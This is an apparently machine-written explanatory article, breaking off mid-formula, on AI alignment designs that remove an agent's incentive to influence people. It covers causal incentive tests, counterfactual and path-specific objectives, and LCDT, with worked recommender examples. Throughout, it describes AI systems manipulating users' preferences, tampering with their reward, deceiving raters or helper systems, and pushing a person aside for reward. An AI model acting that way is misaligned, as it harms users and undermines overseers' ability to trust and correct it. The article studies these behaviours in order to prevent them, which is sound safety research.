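# Incentive-following AI agents: acting on the incentives of an ordinary world instead of reshaping them

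## Following incentives and reshaping them

An incentive-following agent is an AI system that chooses the action that would work best in a fixed reference world, a model in which certain things are beyond its influence, and then takes that action in the real world. Designers hope that such an agent will pursue its task without gaining a reason to manipulate people, tamper with its own evaluation or resist correction. Much of the work on the idea uses the example of a content recommender, software that picks the posts a user sees next and earns a point for every click. It can win clicks by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like, for instance by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to predict.

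In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) regard raising a score by reshaping the situation as a form of cheating in many cases, including news recommendation, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it. The score does not distinguish this from solving the original task, because the designers cared how the result was achieved but specified only the result.

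Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that improving the score would require somebody to write down which preferences users ought to have. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Leaving opinions out of the score, as the click-counting recommender does, doesn't help either, because opinions affect clicks and changing them can still raise the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing the agent's reason to move opinions in any direction.

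### Agents, incentives and causal models

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions, such as which post to show a user with a given browsing history. Utility is the number the agent is meant to maximize, here the number of clicks. Since clicks depend partly on chance, the agent ranks policies by expected utility, which is the average utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

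An incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour would raise the agent's expected score. The incentive is part of the agent's situation, whether or not the agent ever behaves that way. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "present". They call it "revealed" to a learning system if the system, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance, and "hidden" if not. The system "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

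A recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to drive some users away whenever the remaining ones are easier to predict. A learning algorithm that doesn't take into account how its choices change the audience will not discover this incentive. An algorithm that could discover it may still fail to, because the learning problem is too hard or because another strategy raises its score more. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, therefore treat incentives as only some of the influences on an agent's behaviour, alongside limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm. Incentives are attractive to study because an analyst can do so without fully understanding how the system works internally.

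*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinion towards more conservative positions. Earlier work that switched the algorithm off on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X experiment shows that a feed can change opinions, but it does not show whether X's algorithm favours certain posts because changed opinions bring more engagement later. A feed that ranked posts only by their immediate appeal might produce the same shift. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentional and covert influence, say it is unclear whether current systems manipulate anyone.

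Researchers use causal graphs to say precisely which influences an agent has reason to use. Each variable is a node, and each direct influence is an arrow. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a small causal graph for the recommender, in which the posts the user sees directly influence both the user's opinion and the clicks, and the opinion also directly influences the clicks. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which node is the agent's decision and which is its utility. The paper uses these diagrams to derive a formal test for when an agent has a reason to influence something. For every variable other than the decision, the model includes a function that computes it from its direct causes and a random input. The agent supplies the function for the decision, which is called the policy.

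An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The intervention puts a six on every face of the red die. The green die and the addition rule stay the same, and the average score rises from 7 to 9.5.

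A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had under an intervention, with the random inputs held at their actual values. An example is whether a user, in the same mood, would have clicked on a post if she had not watched last week's videos. Counterfactuals can also be nested, as when one asks how likely a user would be to click on one post if her opinions were those she would have formed after seeing a different post. Even if no real user is ever in that condition, the model gives a definite probability of a click. A designer can therefore score an action on some of its consequences and disregard the rest.

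### Planning in one world, acting in another

Let M be a causal model of the real world with the agent's decision left open. The designer replaces some of the mechanisms in M and obtains a second model, M_s, the reference world. The agent then finds the policy that does best in the second model,

π_s = the policy π that maximises E[U | π, M_s],

where U is utility and E is the expected value, and carries out π_s in M.

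Holtman proposed counterfactual planning, which has exactly this form, for hypothetical systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman draws separate diagrams for the world an agent learns from and the world it plans in. The deliberate departure from reality is in the planning diagram, so the agent need not hold false beliefs about its surroundings. Farquhar and colleagues arrive at the same structure by restricting which effects of an action count towards its score. They show that a policy that is optimal under the restricted score is also optimal for ordinary utility in a modified model, so one can find their agent's incentives by looking at the modified model.

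This design does not change the real incentives. Changed opinions would still bring the recommender more clicks, but it chooses as though they would not. As a result, π_s can never score higher in M than the optimal policy for M, and it will often score lower.

The scheme leaves the designer three choices: what to cut, what to put in its place, and what to leave real.

To make the cut, the recommender's designer could either remove the influence of posts on opinions or leave that influence in the model and stop changed opinions from affecting the score. Everitt and colleagues do the latter by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, so a change in the user's actual opinions no longer affects the score.

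The replacement value could be the opinions the user held at the outset, or the opinions the user would have formed if the agent had taken some default action. These differ for anyone whose views drift over time for reasons other than the agent's influence. Either way, the designer has to estimate the value from data. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's (2021) post *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman doubted that this could be done without significant drawbacks. An accurate model of one person's original opinions is very hard to build from that person's past clicks. Pooling clicks from many users makes it harder to separate original opinions from influenced ones. Learning from only one post per user would work, on Holtman's account, but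 leaves so little training data that recommendations may become much worse.

Armstrong and Gorman themselves object that it is unclear what should stay real in the reference world. They describe a mobile game that matches a newcomer against a stronger player who has an expensive sword. The newcomer loses, concludes that the sword is the key to success, and buys one. Suppose the designer now scores each match on what the newcomer would buy with her original ranking of the items. The defeat has also taught her something about how the game works, and that knowledge affects her purchases too. The instruction to restore her original ranking has no definite meaning until someone decides whether the reference world includes this new knowledge. Armstrong and Gorman compare it to a partial derivative, which is undefined until one specifies which other variables stay constant.

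Holtman drew the game in more detail and treated the knowledge the same way as the ranking. But the more variables a designer treats this way instead of leaving them real, the less able the agent is to do its job. Holtman remarks that if this is taken far enough, a random number generator could pick the opponents with less trouble.

### Cats and pandas

Holtman gives an example small enough to calculate in full. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, and the link to each one appears at the bottom of the one before. At each link the user either clicks or leaves the site. She clicks with probability 0.5 if the next post is about cats and 0.4 if it is about pandas, but reading one panda post changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every further panda post.

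Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ clicks, or about 0.97. With five panda posts, the user clicks the first with probability 0.4 and, if they do, clicks the other four as well. The average is then 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks, so a recommender that maximises clicks in the real world shows pandas.

In the reference world, the user's opinion of pandas does not change. Each panda link has a probability of 0.4 no matter how many panda posts she has read, so the sum becomes 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66.

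| Sequence | Expected clicks in the real world (M) | Expected clicks in the reference world (M_s) |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

No mixture of cats and pandas beats the better sequence in either column. The agent that plans in M_s therefore shows cats and gets 0.97 clicks per visitor, when 2.0 were possible. Holtman calls this a type of myopia because the agent manipulates the user's opinion less than it would need to in order to maximise clicks.

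The result depends on the numbers. If the first panda link had a probability of 0.6, five panda posts would yield about 1.38 clicks even with opinions held fixed. The agent would then show pandas, and the user's opinion would change as a by-product, since the agent chose the posts for their appeal to the user as she was. Holtman makes the general point with a recommender that has only opinion-changing posts to show, so opinions will change whatever it shows and however it decides. Holtman therefore prefers to say that the technique suppresses an incentive, where others say that it removes one.

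### Neighbouring ideas

Incentive-following is easy to confuse with other proposals for making AI systems behave well, such as obedience. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes a system whose central goal is to do what someone tells it. This specifies where the agent's task comes from, but not which means the agent has reason to use. If the agent is scored on fulfilling instructions, it gains when its user starts asking for easier things, which is the same problem the recommender has. A designer could combine the two ideas by treating the user's wishes as fixed in the reference world.

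Another proposal is to learn from people what they value. Krueger and colleagues call learning from human feedback promising, but note that it runs into the same difficulty, since a system can please people more by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. They present managing incentives as a complement to this kind of learning. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that reward modelling, which trains a system to predict human judgements, directly tackles the difficulty of specifying a reward, while their approach tries to sidestep it. A single recommender can use both, since its designers may know exactly how to price the bandwidth it uses but not how to score a change in a user's politics.

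Economists have long studied how to shape conduct through rewards and penalties. *Alignment as equilibrium design* starts from Gary Becker's model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI system that cares about reward to a hungry dog that works hard for food while the trainer is watching, but much less reliably when it is out of sight or has found spilled food. Both papers concern the payoffs that an agent meets in the real world, M. An incentive-following design leaves those payoffs alone and changes the model in which the agent compares its options.

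Impact measures penalise an agent for changing things. Ward and colleagues write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, "don't try to influence". An agent penalised whenever a user's preferences depart from a baseline has a reason to stop her from developing new interests, whereas an agent indifferent to her preferences does not. Krueger and colleagues often prefer indifference, because they do not want to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence.

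"Standard incentives" is a convenient label for what an incentive-following agent responds to, namely the incentives that exist in M_s, as opposed to those in M. No single paper establishes the term. The idea appears across work on causal incentives, path-specific objectives and counterfactual planning, where the three choices are made differently.

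## How to tell that an agent has a reason to influence something

Before a designer can stop a recommender from gaining from changed opinions, they have to know whether it does. In the cats and pandas example, they can find out by calculating the score of every strategy. Everitt and colleagues give a general definition of such a gain and a test for it that needs only the causal diagram, with no numbers.

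The definition requires a model in which counterfactuals have exact values, so it uses a structural causal influence model. This consists of a causal influence diagram, a random input for every variable, and a function for every variable except the decision. The random inputs represent whatever the diagram leaves out. They are independent of one another and follow a known probability distribution. Once the agent adopts a policy, the decision has a function too, so expected utilities, interventions and nested counterfactuals all have definite values.

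### The definition

One way to look for incentives is to ask what an agent would do if it could magically set a variable to any value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used this test to define an "intervention incentive". In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that this definition is too broad, because a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Their definition counts only the influence that the agent's decision actually has.

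Take a variable X, and let d be a possible decision. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision went on affecting everything else. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy π, there are an observation o that can occur and a decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | o, π] ≠ E[U | o, π].

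In words, the condition holds if expected utility changes when the agent acts optimally but X alone takes the value that another decision would have given it. The agent's influence on X then affects its score. The effect can be positive or negative, so the condition also covers a recommender whose best posts happen to put users off and lose it some clicks. In their essay on incentives, Everitt and colleagues explain the formula by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in all other ways. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

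In Holtman's example, the best policy is to show five panda posts, which gets 2.0 expected clicks. Let X be the user's opinion of pandas, and let d be the decision to show five cat posts, which would not have changed X. If the user saw the panda posts but X stayed as it would have been under d, she would click 0.66 times on average. Because this differs from 2.0, the recommender has an incentive to control her opinion.

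Because the condition must hold for every optimal policy, an incentive can disappear when another policy becomes equally good. Suppose cat posts were popular enough to bring 2.0 clicks as well. Showing cats would then also be optimal, and a recommender that shows cats gains nothing from anyone's opinion of pandas. By the definition there would no longer be an incentive, even though an agent that maximises clicks might still choose to show pandas.

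Carey and colleagues called this a control incentive. Armstrong and Gorman then pointed out that an agent without one may still influence X as a side effect of pursuing its objective. In a reply under *Counterfactual control incentives*, the framework's developers agreed and said they had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. They said it captures an agent's instrumental goals, the things it would bring about as a means to utility.

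An incentive of this kind is close to an intention, but not the same. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), compares it with two definitions of intent. Under the older one, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to influence X if a worse policy would have done as well as the best one had the best policy's effect on X been guaranteed. Carey adds the reverse condition, that the best policy would have done as badly as the worse one if it had lost its effect on X.

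The two definitions of intent give different answers in the panda example. On the older definition, the recommender does not intend to change the user's opinion, because even if she were guaranteed to come to like pandas, showing her cats would still get 0.97 clicks, fewer than the 2.0 from showing pandas. On Carey's definition it does intend to, because without the change of opinion panda posts would get 0.66 clicks, fewer than cats. If the first panda link had a probability of 0.6, pandas would get 3.0 clicks with the change of opinion and 1.38 without it. Pandas would then get more clicks than cats either way, so neither definition would find intent, but the instrumental control incentive would remain. Carey also evaluates intent in a model of what the agent believes, and incentives in a model of how things are.

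### A test that needs only the diagram

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

If there is no such path, either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect utility. In the first case, X_d is the same as X. In the second, replacing X's value does not change utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal whatever functions the model contains, so there is no incentive.

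Suppose a path runs from the decision through X to utility. The proof uses a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision stays at 1 but X takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the variables after X copy that 0 and utility falls to 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence X in this model.

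The first half makes the test sound, so when it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has one. The second half makes it complete, meaning that it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the diagram alone. When the diagram has a path, completeness guarantees only that some model with that diagram has an incentive, not that every model does. The copying model is an artificial case, and a real recommender might change opinions without changing the average number of clicks.

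Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often a path comes with an actual incentive. A proof might resemble the known result that variables connected in a causal graph are statistically dependent in almost all models with that graph. Even then, the test would not measure an incentive's strength, because the diagram is the same whether the incentive is worth one click in a million or a doubling of the site's traffic.

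In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, so an incentive to control those opinions is possible. Her original opinions affect her later ones, and they also affect the choice of posts through the recommender's model of them. No path leads from the posts back to the original opinions, so the test rules out an incentive to control them. If the designer changes the score so that the later opinions no longer affect it, the incentive to control them disappears, but the direct path from posts to clicks still gives the recommender a reason to find posts that people like. In comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman cautions that removing one path to utility may leave the agent others.

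Ward and colleagues apply the test to systems that learn from human ratings. Someone who rates a summary has to read it first, so the system's output can affect the rater's judgement, which determines the score. A popular remedy is to give the rater a helper system that points out omissions and warns of manipulation. But the output can still affect the score through the rater, and the learning system now also has a possible incentive to deceive the helper. The helper may well make deception harder, but the test does not measure how hard deception is.

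*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method in which later rewards do not count in favour of an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, each action has paths to reward through all the states that follow. Under the new method, the only paths run through the next state and the rewards for that step. The paper's theorem states that the new agent has control incentives on these variables and none on later ones. The test proves the absence of incentives on later variables, but it shows only that incentives on the next state and that step's rewards are possible.

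### Responding to things and affecting them

An agent can be sensitive to a variable without controlling it, and can change a variable without gaining from the change. The essay by Everitt and colleagues has an example about a Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn, which makes these cases easy to separate. If watering also changes the groundwater level, the diagram has these arrows:

- weather → forecast → sprinkler → greenness of the grass → Jones's satisfaction
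- weather → greenness of the grass
- newspaper's arrival → sprinkler
- sprinkler → groundwater

The sprinkler is the decision and Jones's satisfaction is the utility. Jones sees the forecast and knows whether the newspaper has come. He doesn't care about the groundwater.

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the agent's decision while the policy stayed the same. The diagram allows a response incentive if the decision can affect utility, the variable leads to something the agent observes, and that observation can give the agent useful information that its other observations do not. Jones should respond to the forecast, and through it to the weather, but he has no reason to respond to the newspaper.

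Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive, which compares optimal policies with a baseline policy such as never watering. An impact incentive exists if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where the baseline would have left it. The diagram allows one whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if the variable itself does not affect the utility. If the decision had no effect on utility, the baseline would be as good as any other policy, so an optimal agent would not need to change anything.

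| Variable | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Possible | No | No |
| Forecast | Possible | No | No |
| Newspaper's arrival | No | No | No |
| Greenness of the grass | No | Possible | Possible |
| Groundwater | No | No | Possible |

The groundwater case prompted the change of name. Jones affects the groundwater every time he waters, but none of his satisfaction comes from that effect. Suppose the council fines him for any change his sprinkler makes to the groundwater level. The fine adds an arrow from the groundwater to his satisfaction, which creates a path from the sprinkler through the groundwater to his satisfaction. Carey points out that impact penalties generally give the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable they protect in this way.

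Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. An agent that people may need to switch off should respond to the instruction to stop, but a university that predicts applicants' grades would not want its predictions to respond to race. In Carey's example, the predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on the grade, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Race may have a response incentive even though the predictor never observes it, because the school carries information about the grade. Hiding the school from the predictor removes this incentive.

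### What the results depend on

The tests are sound only for models that fit the diagram. If a designer forgets that posts affect a user's mood, the test may miss a variable that the recommender has good reason to influence. Carey thinks the tests are most useful to people who know what affects what but not how strongly, which is common when many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices. With plenty of experimental data, one could calculate many safety and fairness properties directly, without the diagram. Some situations do not fit a fixed diagram, for instance when certain variables exist only if the agent has taken a particular course of action.

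The test's result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. In the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman remarks that replacing a path through a variable with a single arrow always gives a model that makes the same predictions. If the diagram has an arrow straight from posts to clicks and no variable for opinions, the test can't find an incentive to influence opinions, even though the recommender is the same.

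A more awkward example in Carey's thesis is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. One can treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward. Its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. One can equally treat only the part that picks actions as the agent. Its utility is the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action but not on the next state, so this agent has no such incentive. The physical system is the same under both descriptions, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

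Ward and colleagues describe a way to decide which variable should count as the decision. The analyst considers what would happen if some part of the situation, such as how people give feedback, were changed and the system retrained. In their example, the internals of the neural network would change but the way they produce behaviour would not, so the internals are the decision. Carey considers this kind of approach promising but finds that it still depends on which variables the analyst includes and which ones they treat as mechanisms.

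The definitions also assume optimal behaviour. Carey and colleagues say only that incentives let us predict behaviour imperfectly, assuming the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. Learning systems can miss incentives that exist, and a recommender may shift opinions because of a quirk in its training, even when doing so doesn't increase its reward.

### More than one decision

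The results so far cover a single decision, but most agents act repeatedly. In their essay, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend the results to repeated decisions. The first is to hold every other decision to a fixed policy, but policies usually adapt when circumstances change. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as one large decision, but this works only when there is a single agent, and we can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

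Whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a decision can depend on how well it makes its other decisions. Carey's thesis illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9-9, where the agent enters one digit and then the other. If the first digit was 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because the lock opens only if that is also 9. If the first was 8, the agent has no such incentive, because no second digit can open the lock.

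Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. An incentive at a given decision may exist under all policies for the other decisions, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies those listed after it. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit exists under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

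Because of this ordering, the single-decision test can still rule out an incentive. The analyst picks one decision, treats all the others as chance events, and looks for a path from that decision through the variable to utility. If there is none, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable at that decision, in any of the four versions. Carey proves the same for response and impact incentives, using the test for each. If there is a path, some policy for the other decisions could give rise to the incentive, though it may be one that no sensible agent would follow.

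Incentives are harder to identify when there are several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing incentive results as limited to one agent and one decision, and offers causal models of games as a basis for extending them. Carey expects the single-agent tests to make errors in both directions when a rival acts strategically. The diagram may allow some incentives that the rival's own interests rule out. The tests could also miss a variable that the agent has a reason to influence, because a rival who observes the agent's policy and adapts to it creates a channel of influence that the original diagram does not contain.

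## Scoring actions with chosen influences removed

An agent can gain from changing a person's opinions only if a causal path runs from its decision through those opinions to its score. A designer can break the path by changing which of the agent's influences the score counts. Three constructions do this, each removing more of the agent's influence than the one before. The counterfactual objective leaves changed opinions out of the prediction of clicks. The path-specific objective leaves out every effect the agent has, now or later, on a protected part of the world. Under the decision theory LCDT, the agent plans as though it had no effect on any other decision-maker.

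### Predicting clicks from the original opinions

Carey and colleagues leave the influence of posts on opinions alone and change what the recommender earns points for.

Let U_{d,x} be the number of clicks if the recommender shows the posts d and the user's later opinions have the value x. Let X_d be the opinions she would form after seeing d, and X_0 her original opinions. An ordinary recommender chooses d to maximise

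E[U_{d,X_d}].

The counterfactual objective substitutes X_0 for X_d, so the recommender maximises

E[U_{d,X_0} | m],

where m is what it knows about her original opinions. The posts still affect the score directly, but no longer by way of opinions.

The recommender has to predict the clicks in the second formula. Nobody can count them directly, because the person who clicks is always the user as she is now. Carey and colleagues suggest either learning the prediction from users who have each seen only one post, or using a model that assumes reading one post does not change the chance of a click on another.

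The independence assumption doesn't help if the data already contain the influence. Suppose a site has always shown the five panda posts from Holtman's example. Of every ten visitors, four click the first link and then the other four links, while six see only the first link and don't click it. The site's logs therefore contain 26 links seen and 20 clicks. A model that treats the posts as independent will estimate a 0.77 chance of a click on a panda post, although a user whose opinions haven't been changed by the posts clicks with probability 0.4. A recommender scored by this model would choose pandas over cats because the score would again include the effect of changing users' opinions. Using only the first link that each visitor saw would give the correct estimate of 0.4.

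*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If the designers train the click predictor on past user data, different reactions would produce a different predictor, and a recommender trained on its predictions would choose different posts. The recommender's behaviour would then depend on how its posts change people, which the paper interprets as influencing people in a goal-directed way. But the causal influence diagram is the same however the designers obtained the predictor. The paper concludes that one can trust incentive analysis based on a diagram only when none of the model's functions, apart from the agent's policy, depends on the others.

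### Path-specific effects

The path-specific objective extends the idea to agents that act many times. Over many steps, an agent's influence can be less direct. For example, a good recommendation makes a user visit more often, and frequent visits may change her opinions.

The method builds on a definition that Judea Pearl published in 2001, which researchers have used especially in medicine, to measure how much of a cause's effect travels along particular paths. It compares an action a with a baseline action ā. The analyst decides which arrows in the causal graph may carry the influence of switching from ā to a, and cuts the others. Every variable in the modified model keeps its function, but the inputs differ:

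f̄(kept causes, cut causes, ε) = f(kept causes, cut causes as they would be under ā, ε),

where ε stands for the random inputs. A cause at the start of a kept arrow passes on the value it has in the modified model. A cause at the start of a cut arrow passes on the value it would have had under ā, with the same random inputs. The path-specific effect of a on utility is the difference between the utility of a and the utility of ā in the modified model.

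In the panda example, the baseline ā is five cat posts and the action a is five panda posts. With the arrow from posts to opinions cut, the user's opinion of pandas is what it would have been after five cat posts, so the panda posts get 0.66 clicks, compared with 0.97 for the baseline. The path-specific effect of switching to pandas is a loss of 0.31 clicks, whereas the total effect is a gain of 1.03.

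Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure into an objective. They divide the state of the world at each step t into a delicate part Z_t, such as the user's preferences, and a robust part S_t, which covers everything else. From the present step onwards, they cut the arrows to the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. If they cut only the arrows from the actions, an action could still change the delicate state through the robust one. They keep the arrows out of the delicate state, so preferences still affect clicks.

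An agent's best action now may depend on what it will do later, so the objective treats its later actions as following a given policy π. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the path-specific objective then equals

U_{π, Z_ā, a},

minus a constant. This is the total reward if the agent takes a now and follows π afterwards, while the delicate state develops as it would have done under ā. The constant is the expected utility of the baseline action. It is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action comes out best.

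### Training with a path-specific objective

Training an agent on this objective involves the following steps.

1. The designer draws a causal graph and decides which parts of the state are delicate.
2. The designer chooses a default action, ideally one that a trustworthy policy would take, and a policy for the steps after it.
3. Starting from the present state, the training program forecasts how the delicate state would develop under the default. It can simulate the default policy, apply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or simply hold the delicate state at its present value.
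4. The program simulates a candidate action, taking later actions from the agent's current policy. At each simulated step it overwrites the delicate state with the forecast, so that rewards and the robust state respond to the forecast value.
5. The program adds up the simulated rewards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions with higher totals more likely.
6. The agent acts in the real environment, where its action may change the delicate state after all. The next forecast starts from whatever state results.

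Whichever forecast is used, it must not depend on the agent's action or on anything the action causes, because that would reopen the path. Farquhar and colleagues add that the forecast should not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, so that the standard proofs that training converges still apply.

Step 4 needs a simulator because no experiment can measure the path-specific effect beyond a single time step. The robust state one step ahead affects later rewards along a kept path and the later delicate state along a cut path. The calculation uses the value this state has under a for the kept path and the value it would have had under ā for the cut path, but in any real trial the state has only one value. A simulator can run both actions with the same random inputs and combine the results. Without a simulator, the designer has to make further assumptions or accept an approximation.

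If the forecast of someone's preferences is wrong, the agent will misjudge which posts she would like, but it still can't raise its score by changing her preferences, because nothing it does affects the forecast.

The framework covers several earlier proposals. Farquhar and colleagues show that scoring a recommender with a frozen model of its user's preferences, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, amounts to holding the delicate state at a fixed value. Other proposals aim to stop an agent from tampering with its reward. In decoupled approval, the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the reward, and the agent receives feedback not on the action it took but on another action drawn from the same policy.

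### Three conditions on the protected state

The argument that this makes an agent safe depends on three properties of the protected state, identified by Farquhar and colleagues. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, manipulable if it is easy to harm on purpose, and stable if actions not meant to harm it are unlikely to do so. A delicate state is both subtle and manipulable.

Designers don't simply write a better reward because the delicate state is subtle. If they could say exactly which changes to it were bad and by how much, they could penalise those changes and leave the agent free to make good ones. Farquhar and colleagues list five obstacles to doing this. There may be no ethical ranking of the state's possible values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may be unable to enforce a penalty, because if the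 delicate state is the hardware that computes the reward, an agent that changes the hardware may also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the agent to pursue a particular value, such as a particular market price for an asset. Or the designers may want to divide up responsibilities, much as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

The incentive to influence a state is dangerous because the state can be manipulated. If deliberate influence on the state could do no harm, removing the agent's reason to exert it would reduce reward with no benefit to the designer.

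Stability has a different role, which begins once the incentive is gone. The agent's actions still affect the delicate state in the real world, so removing the incentive makes the outcome safe only if these side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut even if someone uses it as a mallet. Another comparison is software that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work. This protects well against accidents but not at all against an attacker, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose. Proving that a real system has this property remains an open problem.

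### Two experiments

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and their position is the delicate state. The agent can push them into the river, which clears the path but gives no reward itself.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. For the path-specific agent, the training program fixes the person's position as "on the path". In that model, the short way stays blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent can score at most 1 and takes the long way.

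Farquhar and colleagues also score each agent on an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for pushing. This return represents what the designers want but could not write down if the state were truly subtle. They also test a clumsy version of the path-specific agent, which takes a random action one time in ten.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
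| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The clumsy agent sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short route, because the next forecast starts from the person's actual position. An agent that ignored the person's position would take the long route even when the path was clear, and would get a lower oracle return.

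With these payoffs, the path-specific agent also has no reason to avoid pushing the person. Pushing and then walking the long way would also total 1 in the modified model, so the agent would avoid it only because of a tie-break or a small penalty for delay.

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose an article for each user and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click return more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. The networks learn from clicks at every step. Every ten steps, population-based training also replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This replacement favors networks that have made their users more predictable.

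Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they think a service may try to win loyalty by being good but should not try to change people's tastes. They change only the score used for copying, basing it on clicks from users whose preferences follow a forecast. They try three forecasts: the original preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule that slightly strengthens each user's favourite topic at every step. For comparison, they run the unmodified system, a recommender that chooses at random, and a remedy from Krueger and colleagues that moves each network to a different group of users at every step.

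Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three forecasts reduced the change in preferences compared with the unmodified system. The forecast from random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. Moving the networks between groups of users slowed the networks' learning at first, and preferences changed less. Later, it made the networks more accurate. Accurate networks repeatedly show people the same topics, so preferences ended up changing more.

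Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated users grow fonder of anything they see. The experiments show that the method works as intended when the designers wrote the whole simulated world and can compute exactly what would have happened under another policy. They don't test whether anyone could predict a real person's preferences well enough for the method to work.

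### An agent that sees no influence on others

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger go further and score actions as if the agent had no influence on any other decision-maker. They want to prevent deception but doubt that anyone can define it precisely enough to forbid it, so they look for a broader property that rules it out along with some harmless behaviour.

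Their starting point is causal decision theory, or CDT, under which an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT". An LCDT agent also uses a causal model, but first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. Suppose that another agent would respond to an action a' by doing h with probability P(h | a'). The LCDT agent replaces this with

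P̄(h) = Σ p(a') P(h | a'),

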